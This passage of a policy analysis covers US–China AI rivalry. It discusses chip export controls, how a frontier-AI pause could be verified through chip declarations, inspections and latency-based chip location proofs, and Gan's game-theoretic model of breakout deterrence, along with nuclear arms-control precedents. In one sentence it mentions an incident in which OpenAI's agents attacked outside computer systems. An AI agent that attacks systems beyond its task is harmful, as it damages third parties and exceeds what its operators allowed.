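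As a central estimate, well-enforced chip controls would add about three months to the American lead during 2027, and perhaps six together with the measures against distillation. The effect could be close to zero if Chinese companies find new places to rent chips, and it could approach a year if the shortage slows several generations of models in a row. The controls almost certainly lengthened the lead between 2022 and 2026, since Chinese companies paid such high premiums for smuggled chips, but nobody has a good way to estimate by how many months.

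The American lead averaged seven months from 2023 to 2025, according to Epoch AI. An extra three to six months would make it 10 to 13 months, which might just reach the year that Marsh's Plan B requires. Reaching 24 months, the top of Anthropic's range, would take a far larger increase than current evidence supports. A middle path with patchy enforcement could leave the lead near seven months.

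## How chip export controls affect China's part in verification

Chip export controls may add only a few months to the American lead, but they could matter more for whether a slowdown agreement is possible. Such an agreement would need Chinese officials and companies to help foreigners check that they are complying, and the controls give them reasons both to help and to refuse.

### What China would have to accept

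Verification would start with China declaring its AI chips, their owners and the data centers that hold them. Other governments could check parts of this list on their own, but would struggle to account for smuggled and Chinese-made chips.

Inspectors would then visit the declared sites to count chips, and would need to be able to return at short notice. They would also learn things that have little to do with the agreement, such as who the customers are and how well Chinese equipment works. To know what the chips were doing between visits, the parties would need devices on the chips or on the cables that connect them. Plan A's refitted data centers depend on these devices. They require the most trust, because they stay in the building after the inspectors leave and could do more than their makers admit.

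Under Plan A, the United States would accept the same checks. Nothing that the two governments announced in 2026 includes any of them.

### Leverage

The United States has already traded chips for intrusive conditions. In 2025 it authorized exports equivalent to as many as 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to two companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The Emirates accepted American security conditions, including the removal of Huawei equipment, and promised to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026). Unlike China, the Emirates had no AI chip industry of their own and weren't competing with the United States for the lead in AI.

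China has shown less interest in the chips it can legally buy, the best of which is the H200. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that there had been a "paucity of orders" for the H200 because China was building its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If he is right, offering to let China buy more H200s won't persuade it to let inspectors into its data centers.

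Access to rented Blackwell chips may matter more to China. Washington restricted that access on November 16, and the next day China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and asked the United States to return to "consultation and cooperation," according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry objects to most American controls, so the protest alone shows little about how much China would concede to have this one lifted. Orders for the H200 may be more informative. If they rise in 2027, once Chinese companies have lost their rented servers, the shortage of good chips will be serious enough to give Washington something to trade.

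### Resentment and suspicion

The commerce ministry's reply to Amodei in September shows how the controls can spoil an offer to cooperate. Stan observed that the ministry answered a chief executive's personal essay as though it were White House policy. The state-run newspaper Global Times then quoted three Chinese researchers on the essay. One of them, Xiang Ligang, pointed out that Amodei wanted to restrict China's chips, computing power and models and to widen the American lead, even though he accepted that pacing AI would eventually require China's cooperation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models.

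Xiang describes the essay accurately. Amodei wants to hold China back and also wants its cooperation, and he has an argument for wanting both, but a Chinese official has no obvious reason to see the two as separate. The researchers' comments are better evidence of the official line than of what China's leaders privately think, because a state newspaper chose whom to quote.

Looser controls might not remove the suspicion. Fudan University's paper interprets even the decision to sell China some chips as a form of competition. It argues that a complete cutoff could speed up Chinese substitutes, while limits on the number and performance of chips could keep China in "a long-term follower position" at a lower cost. A reader who accepts this argument will distrust a partial relaxation nearly as much as a ban.

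Suspicion has not yet stopped the AI talks. Beijing sometimes breaks off security talks in protest, and in July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan. It did not break off the AI talks after the chip rule of November 2026, even though the foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it ran counter to what the two sides had agreed (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026).

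### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's central estimate is that about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025 came from smuggled chips. A Chinese declaration of its chips would either omit these and be badly incomplete, or include them and in effect admit to the smuggling.

An American rule called General Prohibition 10 makes this worse. According to Fudan University, it bars anyone who knows or has reason to know that a chip was exported illegally from taking part in any transaction involving that chip. The rule applies to companies that service the chip as well as those that use it. A Chinese company that declared its smuggled servers could therefore lose its foreign suppliers and expose the middlemen who helped it. Technicians who fitted monitoring devices to those servers might also be breaking American law, unless the agreement exempted them.

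An amnesty for declared chips would solve most of this problem. It would reward smugglers, which Congress would dislike, but it wouldn't require Washington to sell China any new chips, so a planner who wants to keep the controls could accept it more easily than ending them.

Even with an amnesty, inspectors would have trouble knowing whether all smuggled chips had been declared. Epoch AI's range for the number of smuggled chips is so wide that a declaration of 500,000 H100-equivalents could cover all of them or less than a third. Plan A's search for existing chips relies partly on customer records, which are missing or false for smuggled chips. That leaves only the search for giant data centers, which buyers of smuggled chips might evade by using smaller buildings.

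Rented chips have been easier for outsiders to see because they sit in foreign data centers whose owners know who is paying. A Malaysian company could show its records to inspectors without anyone entering China. The November rule may improve those records, because exporters will have to find out who the large customers are before they apply for a license. It may also push Chinese labs to work more at home, on chips that outsiders can't count. Planners who want a lead would accept that in order to deny China the better chips, but it would make later verification harder.

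### Chips made in China

Chips smuggled into China were made elsewhere, so foreign sales records may include them, but Huawei's chips may never appear in those records. On Epoch AI's central estimates, Huawei will produce more computing power in 2026 alone than the total smuggled into China through the end of 2025.

Foreigners could still estimate Huawei's production from the machines and memory chips that its suppliers bought abroad. Counting chips as they leave the factory would be more reliable. Few Chinese factories can make advanced AI chips, so a small team of inspectors might be enough if Beijing let them in. Equipment controls would help by limiting the number of factories to watch. This gives anyone who wants verification in five years' time another reason to share Marsh's tentative preference for equipment controls over chip controls.

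Chinese-made chips have one advantage for verification. Beijing wouldn't have to worry about hidden American features in a chip that Huawei designed, and Chinese engineers could build monitoring functions into it themselves. But Washington would have to trust the Chinese design. Monitoring devices outside the chip, on the network cables, might suit both governments better because engineers from the two countries could build or examine them together.

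### Location tracking

A chip that can prove its location could help enforce a ban or verify a treaty. In one method, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server measures the time *t* until the reply arrives. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip can be at most *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometers of the server. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer as long as the key stays inside the chip.

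An American official enforcing an export ban would use location tracking to confirm that chips sold to a Malaysian company were still in Malaysia. A treaty inspector would use it to confirm that chips declared at a site in Inner Mongolia were still near that site. In both cases, a chip that stopped responding would prompt an investigation. Tracking provides most of what a ban requires, but it shows only where a chip is, and a treaty that limited training would also require evidence of what the chip was doing.

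The two uses also differ in who receives the reports. Under a ban, they would go to the US government or an American company, while under a treaty each country would receive reports about the other's chips, and neither could switch the reporting off on its own.

So far, China has encountered verification built into chips only as part of U.S. export controls. In May 2025, members of both houses of Congress introduced bills, each called the Chip Security Act, that would require export-controlled chips to verify their location, to prevent their diversion to places such as China. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip that the U.S. had just allowed it to sell to China again. The regulator cited American lawmakers' demands for tracking and American experts' claims that Nvidia already had the technology to locate chips and shut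 them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors and argued that a kill switch would help hackers.

The bills were not yet law, and the regulator published no evidence that the H20 contained such features. It may also have wanted a reason to steer companies toward Chinese chips. But the proposal alone gave Beijing grounds to treat American hardware as a security risk while Washington was loosening its export controls. The regulator was understandably more worried about remote shutdown than it would be about location reports, yet one version of Plan A would let each government shut down the other's new chips remotely.

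A Fudan University paper's complaint about "one-way transparency" is sometimes relevant here, but it was aimed at a draft American rule, withdrawn in March 2026, that would have covered chip buyers around the world. Companies building medium-sized clusters would have had to disclose the purpose of the data center, the customers renting its chips and the architecture of their models. American officials might also have claimed a right to enter data centers abroad, inspect the servers and read the operating logs. The paper says such requirements would turn data centers in Europe and Southeast Asia into something like American enclaves.

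Treaty inspectors would want much of the same information. If the objection is mainly to one-way transparency, the United States could answer it by opening its own data centers on the same terms. The paper also objects on grounds of sovereignty and data security, which reciprocity would only partly address. A Chinese ministry might refuse to let foreigners read its logs even if it could read American logs in return.

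Using location trackers to enforce an export ban first could make them harder to use for a treaty later. Owners of smuggled chips would have good reason to disconnect them or block the software that answers the tracking server, and legal buyers in China could turn to Huawei. By the time the two governments agreed to share location data, many of the chips they most wanted to find might no longer report it. A ban would, however, fund the technology and test it against people determined to evade it, which treaty planners would otherwise have to arrange themselves. This would help with chips outside China but do little for chips inside the country, where Beijing would have to agree before anyone could rely on the location data.

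### Talks and controls in 2026

The diplomatic record gives some idea of how much the controls have damaged cooperation so far.

| 2026 | Chip controls | Talks on AI |
|---|---|---|
| January | Washington starts considering H200 sales case by case | |
| May | Late in the month, Washington confirms that Chinese subsidiaries abroad need licenses | Trump and Xi meet in Beijing |
| September | Earlier controls remain in force | The two sides hold an AI dialogue, then agree to make it regular and to set up an incident channel |
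| November 16 to 17 | Washington issues the remote-access rule; Beijing threatens countermeasures | |
| November 19 to 20 | The rule takes effect | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen; Bessent announces an agreement on military AI |

Teams led by Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng held the September dialogue in New York. China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, as reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), and expected the follow-up to take place under that mechanism too. By contrast, Washington sent technical experts to the 2024 talks. Officials who negotiate tariffs are well placed to trade chips for safety measures, but they are less likely to know how to inspect a data center.

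A few days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue, with another round due by November, and to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House fact sheet did not define an incident. It was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). In mid-November, the two governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026).

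In a speech on November 10, Bessent said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue and that the United States expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) recalled that in September Trump had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Another account of the speech, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), noted that the dialogue involved no commitment to slow AI development. By early December, neither government appeared to have published results from the November round, which may have been held quietly, delayed or never held.

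The two governments described the Shenzhen meeting differently. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. Later in the interview he described a narrower promise, that no "major military operation" should start without a person involved. The Chinese account, published by the state news agency Xinhua and republished in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), mentions no such agreement. It says Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control. The account doesn't mention chips either, although the threat of countermeasures had come two days earlier. Nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how the military agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge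 of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

China would rather settle AI rules in a broad international forum. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai. Chinese officials presented it mainly as a way to coordinate rules and share AI with poorer countries, which are very different tasks from inspecting data centers. In September 2026, a foreign ministry spokesperson said the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States (Xinhua's Japanese service, 2026).

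Washington opposes global bodies to govern AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, said the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected "a globalist scheme of control." Trump also spoke against global AI regulation in Shenzhen, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). An agreement between two countries need not involve a global body, but it would require the United States to let Chinese inspectors into American data centers. An administration that considers international AI rules a threat would find that hard to accept, regardless of how China felt about chip controls.

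### Three explanations for the talks

Supporters of the controls can argue that the controls helped the talks advance, because China wants better chips and its officials came to a forum where they might eventually get some. However, Beijing agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel without any announced relief from the controls, and then faced a stricter rule seven weeks later. It may have hoped for relief, but it had other reasons to talk, including a tariff truce that both sides wanted to extend and fear of accidents like the one in which OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems.

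Others can say the talks advanced despite the controls, which would mean Beijing can separate its anger about chips from its interest in safety. The Shenzhen meeting is the best evidence for this, since it went ahead on the day the new rule took effect. Biden and Xi had also agreed in November 2024, two years after the main chip controls began, that people and not AI should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Washington tightened the chip controls again about two weeks later.

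The simplest explanation is that the talks required very little of China. It hasn't had to declare a chip, admit an inspector, accept a device or slow down a training run. It can decide for itself whether anything that happens counts as an incident to report. As described so far, Bessent's promise about military AI includes no way to check it. Ng quotes a consultant who thinks the two governments may want to start with something relatively easy, such as farm trade, to build trust before dealing with AI and chip controls. The AI agreements look like easy steps too. This explanation fits the record best, so the record provides little evidence about whether China would accept verification, with or without the controls.

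A more demanding request would help distinguish between the explanations. Washington could propose that each country declare its ten largest AI data centers and let the other visit one of them. It could first make the proposal without offering chips, then later offer some access to them in exchange.

| Explanation | Beijing's answer without a chip offer | Beijing's answer with a chip offer |
|---|---|---|
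| The talks advanced despite the controls | Yes | Yes |
| The talks advanced because of the controls | No | Yes |
| The talks advanced only because they asked for little | No | No |

The test isn't perfect, because Beijing might refuse the first offer in the hope of a better one. A refusal would be stronger evidence if Chinese negotiators said what they wanted in return. Washington's offer to open an American site would also have to be sincere. Otherwise, a Chinese refusal would be no evidence about chip controls.

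Nobody has proposed this exchange publicly, so the next few months will provide only weaker evidence. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, the trade truce runs until January 10, and data centers with large Chinese customers need licenses by mid-February. If Beijing suspends the AI dialogue when those customers lose their servers, resentment of the controls is stronger than the 2026 record suggests. If Beijing offers new safety measures in return for licenses, the controls are working as leverage. If the dialogue continues but the two governments still haven't defined what counts as an incident, that will mainly show that neither finds the dialogue burdensome.

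## Whether a lead or near equality makes a pause easier to keep

If the United States and China agreed to pause frontier AI, each would still have to worry about a breakout, a secret advance by the other during the pause. The danger depends on the response window, the time a country has to detect a breakout and respond before it becomes decisive. A planner who wants an American lead can argue that a bigger lead lengthens this window. But a bigger lead may also leave China with less to gain from keeping the agreement.

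*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) presents an economic model of such a pause between a leader and a follower that resemble the two countries.

### Why a leader that stops stays ahead for a year

Gan's follower does its own research at speed *a* and also learns from the leader, for example by distilling the leader's models or using its algorithms. Gan calls this learning "diffusion" and assumes that it closes a fixed share *δ* of the gap each month, so the follower moves at *a + δG* when the gap is *G*.

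When the leader stops, the follower continues its own research but has less and less left to copy. It catches up after (1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG/a*) months.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* put the American lead at four to eight months and guessed that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan starts from these estimates, using a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up. For both figures to be true, copying has to account for about 80 percent of the follower's progress. Suppose the follower is six units behind and covers one unit a month, 0.8 by copying and 0.2 by its own research. Once the leader stops, the follower covers nearly a full unit in the first month, but copying slows as the gap narrows. The follower covers 0.6 units a month when it is three units behind and barely more than 0.2 at the end, so it takes 12 months to catch up.

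The simpler calculation behind Amodei's limit, which divides the gap by the usual pace of progress, would give only six months. If Gan is right, the United States could stop for about twice that long. However, nobody has measured the 80 percent. It is the share needed for a six-month lead to last 12 months, so it is only as reliable as the AI Futures Project's guess. The share would have to be 94 percent with a four-month lead and 58 percent with an eight-month lead.

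A leader could also slow down without stopping. In the example, the follower never overtakes a leader that continues at a fifth of its old speed, because the follower's own research moves at that same speed. But the gap keeps shrinking, which leaves less time to respond to any surprise.

### What it takes to deter a breakout

Gan then models the pause as a game in which each government either pauses or secretly advances, and both face the same payoffs.

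| Outcome for a country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It breaks out and the rival doesn't answer in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.6 |

These numbers are calculated from simpler ones. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and strategic control is worth another 4. The countries expect to split control equally, for 2 each, unless one of them breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both race. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A mutual pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and a race is worth 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0.

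Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both race. Now suppose that inspectors would discover a breakout at an average rate of *m* times a month, and that the response window is *w* months. They discover it in time with probability 1 − *e*^(−*mw*). The rival then restarts its own program, and the cheat gets the racing payoff of 1.0 instead of 3.2. Cheating stops being worthwhile when *m* is at least *ξ/w*, where *ξ* measures the temptation to break out:

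*ξ* = ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] = 0.383

Both countries will agree to a pause only if enough monitoring to deter cheating also costs each country no more than that country gains by pausing instead of racing. In the example, each country pays 27*m* for monitoring and gains 1.5 from pausing. Therefore 27 × 0.383/*w* can't exceed 1.5, and the window *w* must be at least 6.9 months. Gan calls this minimum the critical window.

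With a 12-month window, only a 32 percent chance of being caught is needed for deterrence in this sense, so a government that cheated anyway would go undetected 68 percent of the time. Governments that feared a reckless or mistaken rival would want far more monitoring, and the burden of it would exceed their gain from the pause sooner.

### The shrinking response window

Compute keeps growing during the pause, and Gan assumes that it doubles every six months. A secret program that starts later has more chips, so it reaches the leader's frozen level faster, even though the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed.

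| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain from pausing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 1.5 |

The cost exceeds the gain after month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but both governments would rather race than pay for the inspections.

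The last date on which the pause holds depends heavily on the price of monitoring. At half the price, the pause holds through month 31.8, when too little of the planned 36 months remains for a cheater to catch up. At double the price, the pause can't begin. The last date also depends on how quickly the leader can restart its program after an alarm. It falls to month 14.8 if restarting takes one month, and to month 10.9 if it takes two.

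Gan chose the price of 27 for illustration, and it covers only the resources that monitoring uses up. Kokotajlo expects monitoring equipment to add no more than 1 percent to the price of a data center, so the monetary cost would be small. But Gan's model leaves out the secrets that inspectors would learn, and a government may consider that a much greater loss than the money spent on equipment.

The agreement could also require both countries to do the same amount of safety research and let inspectors check it. Gan's simulation suggests that this would cut the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by 32 percent. If the assumed 10 percent risk falls by that much, the payoff from pausing rises from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile, so the critical window falls to 5.4 months and the last date moves to month 25.5. The pause would last longer than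 in the main example even if checking the research made monitoring up to 27 percent more expensive.

Slower growth in compute would also help. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, the last date would be month 10.9. Gan takes the growth rate as given, but a treaty could limit it. Tom Davidson has suggested doing this by restricting new data centers instead of algorithms.

### Rivals with similar compute

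The 12-month window exists because the follower depends on copying. Gan then considers a follower that is still six months behind but has more compute, so it keeps pace through its own research.

| Share of follower's progress from copying | Window at the start, in months | Last date for the pause |
|---|---|---|
| 81 percent (main example) | 12.0 | Month 18.9 |
| 61 percent | 9.1 | Month 8.0 |
| 41 percent | 7.6 | Month 2.5 |
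| None | 6.0 | Never possible |

A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. If monitoring cost half as much, the critical window would fall to 3.4 months, so a pause between these two could begin. But by Gan's formula, the pause would last only about five months.

This supports planners who want an American lead in compute before any agreement. It also gives restraint-first planners a reason to hurry, since a pause may become impossible once China stops relying on American models.

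When countries have equal capabilities, any secret progress would put the cheat ahead. If any lead were decisive, the window would be zero, so Gan asks how large a lead the cheat would need. If six months' worth of full-speed progress is decisive, the countries can't sustain a pause. If a decisive lead takes 12 months' worth, they can sustain one until month 12.4, and if it takes 18, until month 22.8, which is later than in the main example. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead in AI would be decisive. If they are right, near equality is much less of an obstacle to a pause than the table suggests.

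### A follower that expects to lose

The main example gives each country half of the control in a race, although one starts six months ahead. If the leader would instead get 55 percent, the follower's payoffs change as follows.

| | Equal shares | Follower expects 45 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 2.5 | 0.9 × (1 + 1.8) − 0.2 = 2.32 |
| Both race | 1.0 | 0.6 × (1 + 1.8) − 0.8 = 0.88 |
| Successful breakout | 3.2 | 3.2 |
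| Gain from pausing | 1.5 | 2.32 − 0.88 = 1.44 |
| Temptation to break out | 0.383 | ln(2.32/1.44) = 0.477 |
| Critical window | 6.9 months | 27 × 0.477/1.44 = 8.9 months |
| Last date for the pause | Month 18.9 | Month 10.8 |

A shift of five percentage points shortens the pause by eight months. A successful breakout is still worth as much to the follower, but the pause and the race are now both worth less to it, so it has more reason to risk a breakout. The pause can last until month 2.9 if the leader expects 60 percent, and until month 25.7 if the leader expects only 45 percent.

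The calculation assumes that a pause preserves the shares the countries would have had in a race. An agreement that promised China a larger share would make it more willing to comply, but the United States would then gain less. The same difficulty appeared in the simple bargaining example, where a larger American lead ruled out an equal split.

Gan varies the length of the lead and the shares of control separately. In practice they would probably move together, because planners want a long lead largely so that the United States will win a race. A longer lead would then lengthen both the actual window and the critical window. Moving from 50 to 55 percent lengthens the critical window by two months, so a policy that shifts the odds that far has to add at least two months to the actual window to leave the pause no worse off.

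### Slowing China's chips or stopping the copying

Gan estimates how much different policies would add to the follower's catch-up time, which is 12 months at the outset.

| Policy | Catch-up time | Chance of catastrophe if the leader pauses alone for as long as it can |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 months | 29 percent |
| Halve the growth of the follower's research capacity | 13.3 months | 24 percent |
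| Cut the speed of its own research by a quarter | 13.5 months | 24 percent |
| Halve diffusion | 14.9 months | 18 percent |

The second and third rows represent chip controls, and the fourth represents better protection of algorithms and models. Halving diffusion adds 2.9 months, more than twice the 1.3 months from halving the growth of research capacity. Of the two, only halving diffusion would make up for a shift to 55 percent on these figures. Gan doesn't estimate what any of the policies would cost or whether a government could achieve them.

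The ranking changes for a long mutual pause, because slower compute growth also makes the window shrink more slowly. In a rough calculation with Gan's equations, with the leader expecting 55 percent, halving diffusion moves the last date from month 10.8 to about month 16, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity moves it to about month 27. A planner who wants the United States to pause alone for a year should therefore put security first, and one who wants a mutual pause of two years or more should care more about chips. But halving the follower's growth would mean that China's compute doubled once a year instead of twice, and chip controls may not achieve that.

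Measures against copying could also backfire. Halving diffusion lengthens the window only if Chinese labs don't make up for it. If they do enough research of their own to keep pace, they become the more independent follower that can catch up in 7.6 months instead of 12.

None of these policies addresses an American breakout. The main example holds China's window for responding to one at 12 months, but American compute would also grow during a pause. If 12 months' worth of secret American progress would be decisive, China's window becomes shorter than America's and the pause fails after month 12.4. Slowing growth in China's chip supply wouldn't prevent this, but limiting new data centers in both countries would help.

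Rules that slow only American labs can do harm if China keeps racing. In Gan's simulation, letting labs use only older models for AI research raises the chance of global catastrophe from 80 to 87 percent, and a ceiling on monthly risk raises it to 97 percent. Both rules slow the leader most when its models are most dangerous, and the follower catches up at that point. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is a mild version of the first rule. Capping the compute that labs use for research and requiring a minimum for safety lowers the risk to 41 percent because it spreads the delay more evenly.

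### How much depends on the payoffs

Gan describes the payoffs as illustrative and says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The results are sensitive to these payoffs. In the simulation, the risk of catastrophe is 80 percent in a race and 2.3 percent with a 36-month mutual pause, compared with 40 and 10 percent in the game. With the simulated risks, the leader would rather keep waiting than answer a breakout by racing. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it. The leader's threat to race becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race safe enough, and the pause is then possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

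So a government can be too frightened of AI to enforce a pause, at least when its only response to cheating is to race. Gan doesn't model two other responses, the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues propose and the destruction of data centers under Plan A. Either could stop the cheating without starting a second dangerous project.

The model also assumes that being overtaken during the pause decides the race, but in its simulation, a follower that cheats for all 36 months overtakes the waiting leader and still loses. Once the follower is ahead, it has nobody to copy, and the original leader restarts and is the first to build AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. A breakout is worth attempting only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example in a war.

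The risk estimates also assume that the first country to finish somehow ends the danger from the other country's AI. Under that assumption, a 24-month mutual pause leaves a 7 percent chance of catastrophe. If the second country instead continues until it also finishes, the chance is 79 percent.

The finding that the window shrinks while compute grows is the most likely to hold up with better data, because it requires only that more chips speed up research. The last dates are much less reliable because they depend on invented payoffs and prices, a guess about catch-up time, and the assumption that inspectors' findings are always true and public.

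### Races without an agreement

An earlier model supports Gan's conclusion about close rivals but gives less reason for optimism about openness. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two countries that each choose how much safety to trade for speed. The winner deploys the technology, and the less safety it chose, the more likely a disaster that hits everyone. If each country knows the other's capability and the better performer always wins, the leader's safety, on a scale from 0 to 1, equals the gap in capability divided by the enmity between them, capped at 1. With enmity at 0.9 and a gap of 0.45, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the laggard 0.05. Halving the gap halves both levels.

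They then varied what the countries know. When capabilities are public, rivals cut fewer corners if they are far apart and more if they are close. On balance, openness reduces the risk if luck plays a large part in who wins, and increases it if a small advantage almost guarantees victory and the rivals are very hostile to each other.

The model has no pauses, agreements or inspectors, so it can't show whether a treaty would hold. But it is relevant to an early step Marsh recommends, an exchange of reports on AI progress. If the reports showed that the two countries were nearly level before any limits were in place, both might speed up. Gan's model can't represent this danger because both countries in it know the gap from the start.

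Two models from 2026 suggest that equality is better. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculated how bad losing control of AI would have to be, relative to the benefit of winning safely, for a country to pause if its rival did. In a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty, their formulas show that evenly matched countries would pause if losing control were at least about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If one country has an 88 percent chance of winning, it will pause in any case, but the laggard will join it only if losing control is at least about 3.6 times as bad as winning is good. A wide lead therefore makes a pause by the leader alone more likely and a mutual pause less likely. Equals can still end up racing if neither trusts the other, and the model doesn't include monitoring, which could reassure them.

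*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies and suggests that the results might also apply to the United States and China. Risk in the model depends only on the more advanced company's AI, so a follower can catch up without adding to the danger and has no reason to stop. In the equilibrium with restraint, the follower races until it catches up, and then both companies hold back. This resembles Plan A, which lets China catch up under a shared ceiling. Restraint is harder to sustain if companies can hide new capabilities for a time, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

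A moderate gap may therefore be best for an agreement. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) studied a pact in which the laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares others in return. They found that when the rewards of winning are high, such a pact prevents a race only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. Gan's numbers are consistent with a similar middle range, because a follower with equal compute leaves too little time to respond, while a follower that expects to lose has too little reason to comply. Neither model shows where the American lead of late 2026 falls in that range, so a planner cannot use either one to decide whether to widen the lead before seeking a pause.

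## Whether nuclear arms control came from American monopoly or from rough parity

No government has yet negotiated a pause in frontier AI, so both sides of the roadmap dispute look for precedents in nuclear arms control. McGuire's plan to widen the American lead before bargaining fits a monopoly thesis, which holds that a rival accepts limits when it is too far behind to expect to win. Salib and Goldstein's demand for equal terms fits a parity thesis, which holds that rivals accept limits when their forces are roughly equal, because one rule can then bind both and neither expects to come out ahead.

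The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, and no arms control agreement was reached in those four years. It had far more weapons than the Soviet Union for most of the next two decades, and by the early 1970s the two arsenals were roughly comparable. The claim that arms control came from American monopoly can therefore be right only if "monopoly" includes large superiority, which makes the treaties of the 1960s the most important evidence for it.

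### Plans made while one country had the bomb

In September 1944, almost a year before Hiroshima, the science officials Vannevar Bush and James Conant warned that other countries could catch up with the American bomb program within four years. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes the plans that followed. In November 1945, Bush proposed giving up the bombs in stages. Governments would first share basic science, then open their facilities to United Nations inspectors, and the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses last. Secretary of State James Byrnes had taken a harder line, but he adopted a version of this plan after finding that the bomb wasn't helping him in talks with the Soviets. His change of position is early evidence against the view that arms control came from American monopoly.

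The most detailed plan was the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946, mostly the work of a panel guided by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The panel thought that inspection alone could not control national programs. It wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium and run every plant that could make bomb material, while countries operated licensed power stations. Any such plant outside the authority's control would itself be a violation, so inspectors wouldn't have to guess its purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would hold them all if the arrangement collapsed. Plan A's proposal to build data centers within a rival's reach responds to the same fear.

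One technically weak part of the plan was the panel's hope of "denaturing" reactor fuel so that nobody could easily make a bomb from it. Other scientists soon objected that this was impractical.

President Truman then chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present an American plan to the United Nations. Baruch kept the international authority but left more of the mining to private companies. He also demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, with no Security Council veto to protect them, and he wanted an early survey of the world's uranium and thorium.

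### Inspection first or a ban first

Baruch presented his plan on June 14, 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with a plan that put the steps in the opposite order.

| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First | Set up the authority and survey uranium supplies | Ban the making, keeping and use of atomic weapons |
| Next | Bring dangerous plants under the authority, with punishments in force | Destroy all existing bombs within three months |
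| Last | Stop making American bombs and dispose of the stock | Consider measures to ensure compliance |

In his speech, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch said the United States would stop making bombs only after controls were working effectively and punishments were in place. Gromyko said checks could wait until a ban was in force, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. He later rejected Baruch's proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts."

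Under the order of steps the United States proposed, the Soviet Union would have revealed its uranium deposits and atomic sites before the United States gave up anything. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto, because Washington could have learned what it wanted and then walked away. Truman's commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, made the same criticism at the time, writing that the Soviets had only two cards to play, American ignorance of their research and of their uranium, and that the plan required them to show both immediately. The United States could also have used the inspectors' findings to choose bombing targets.

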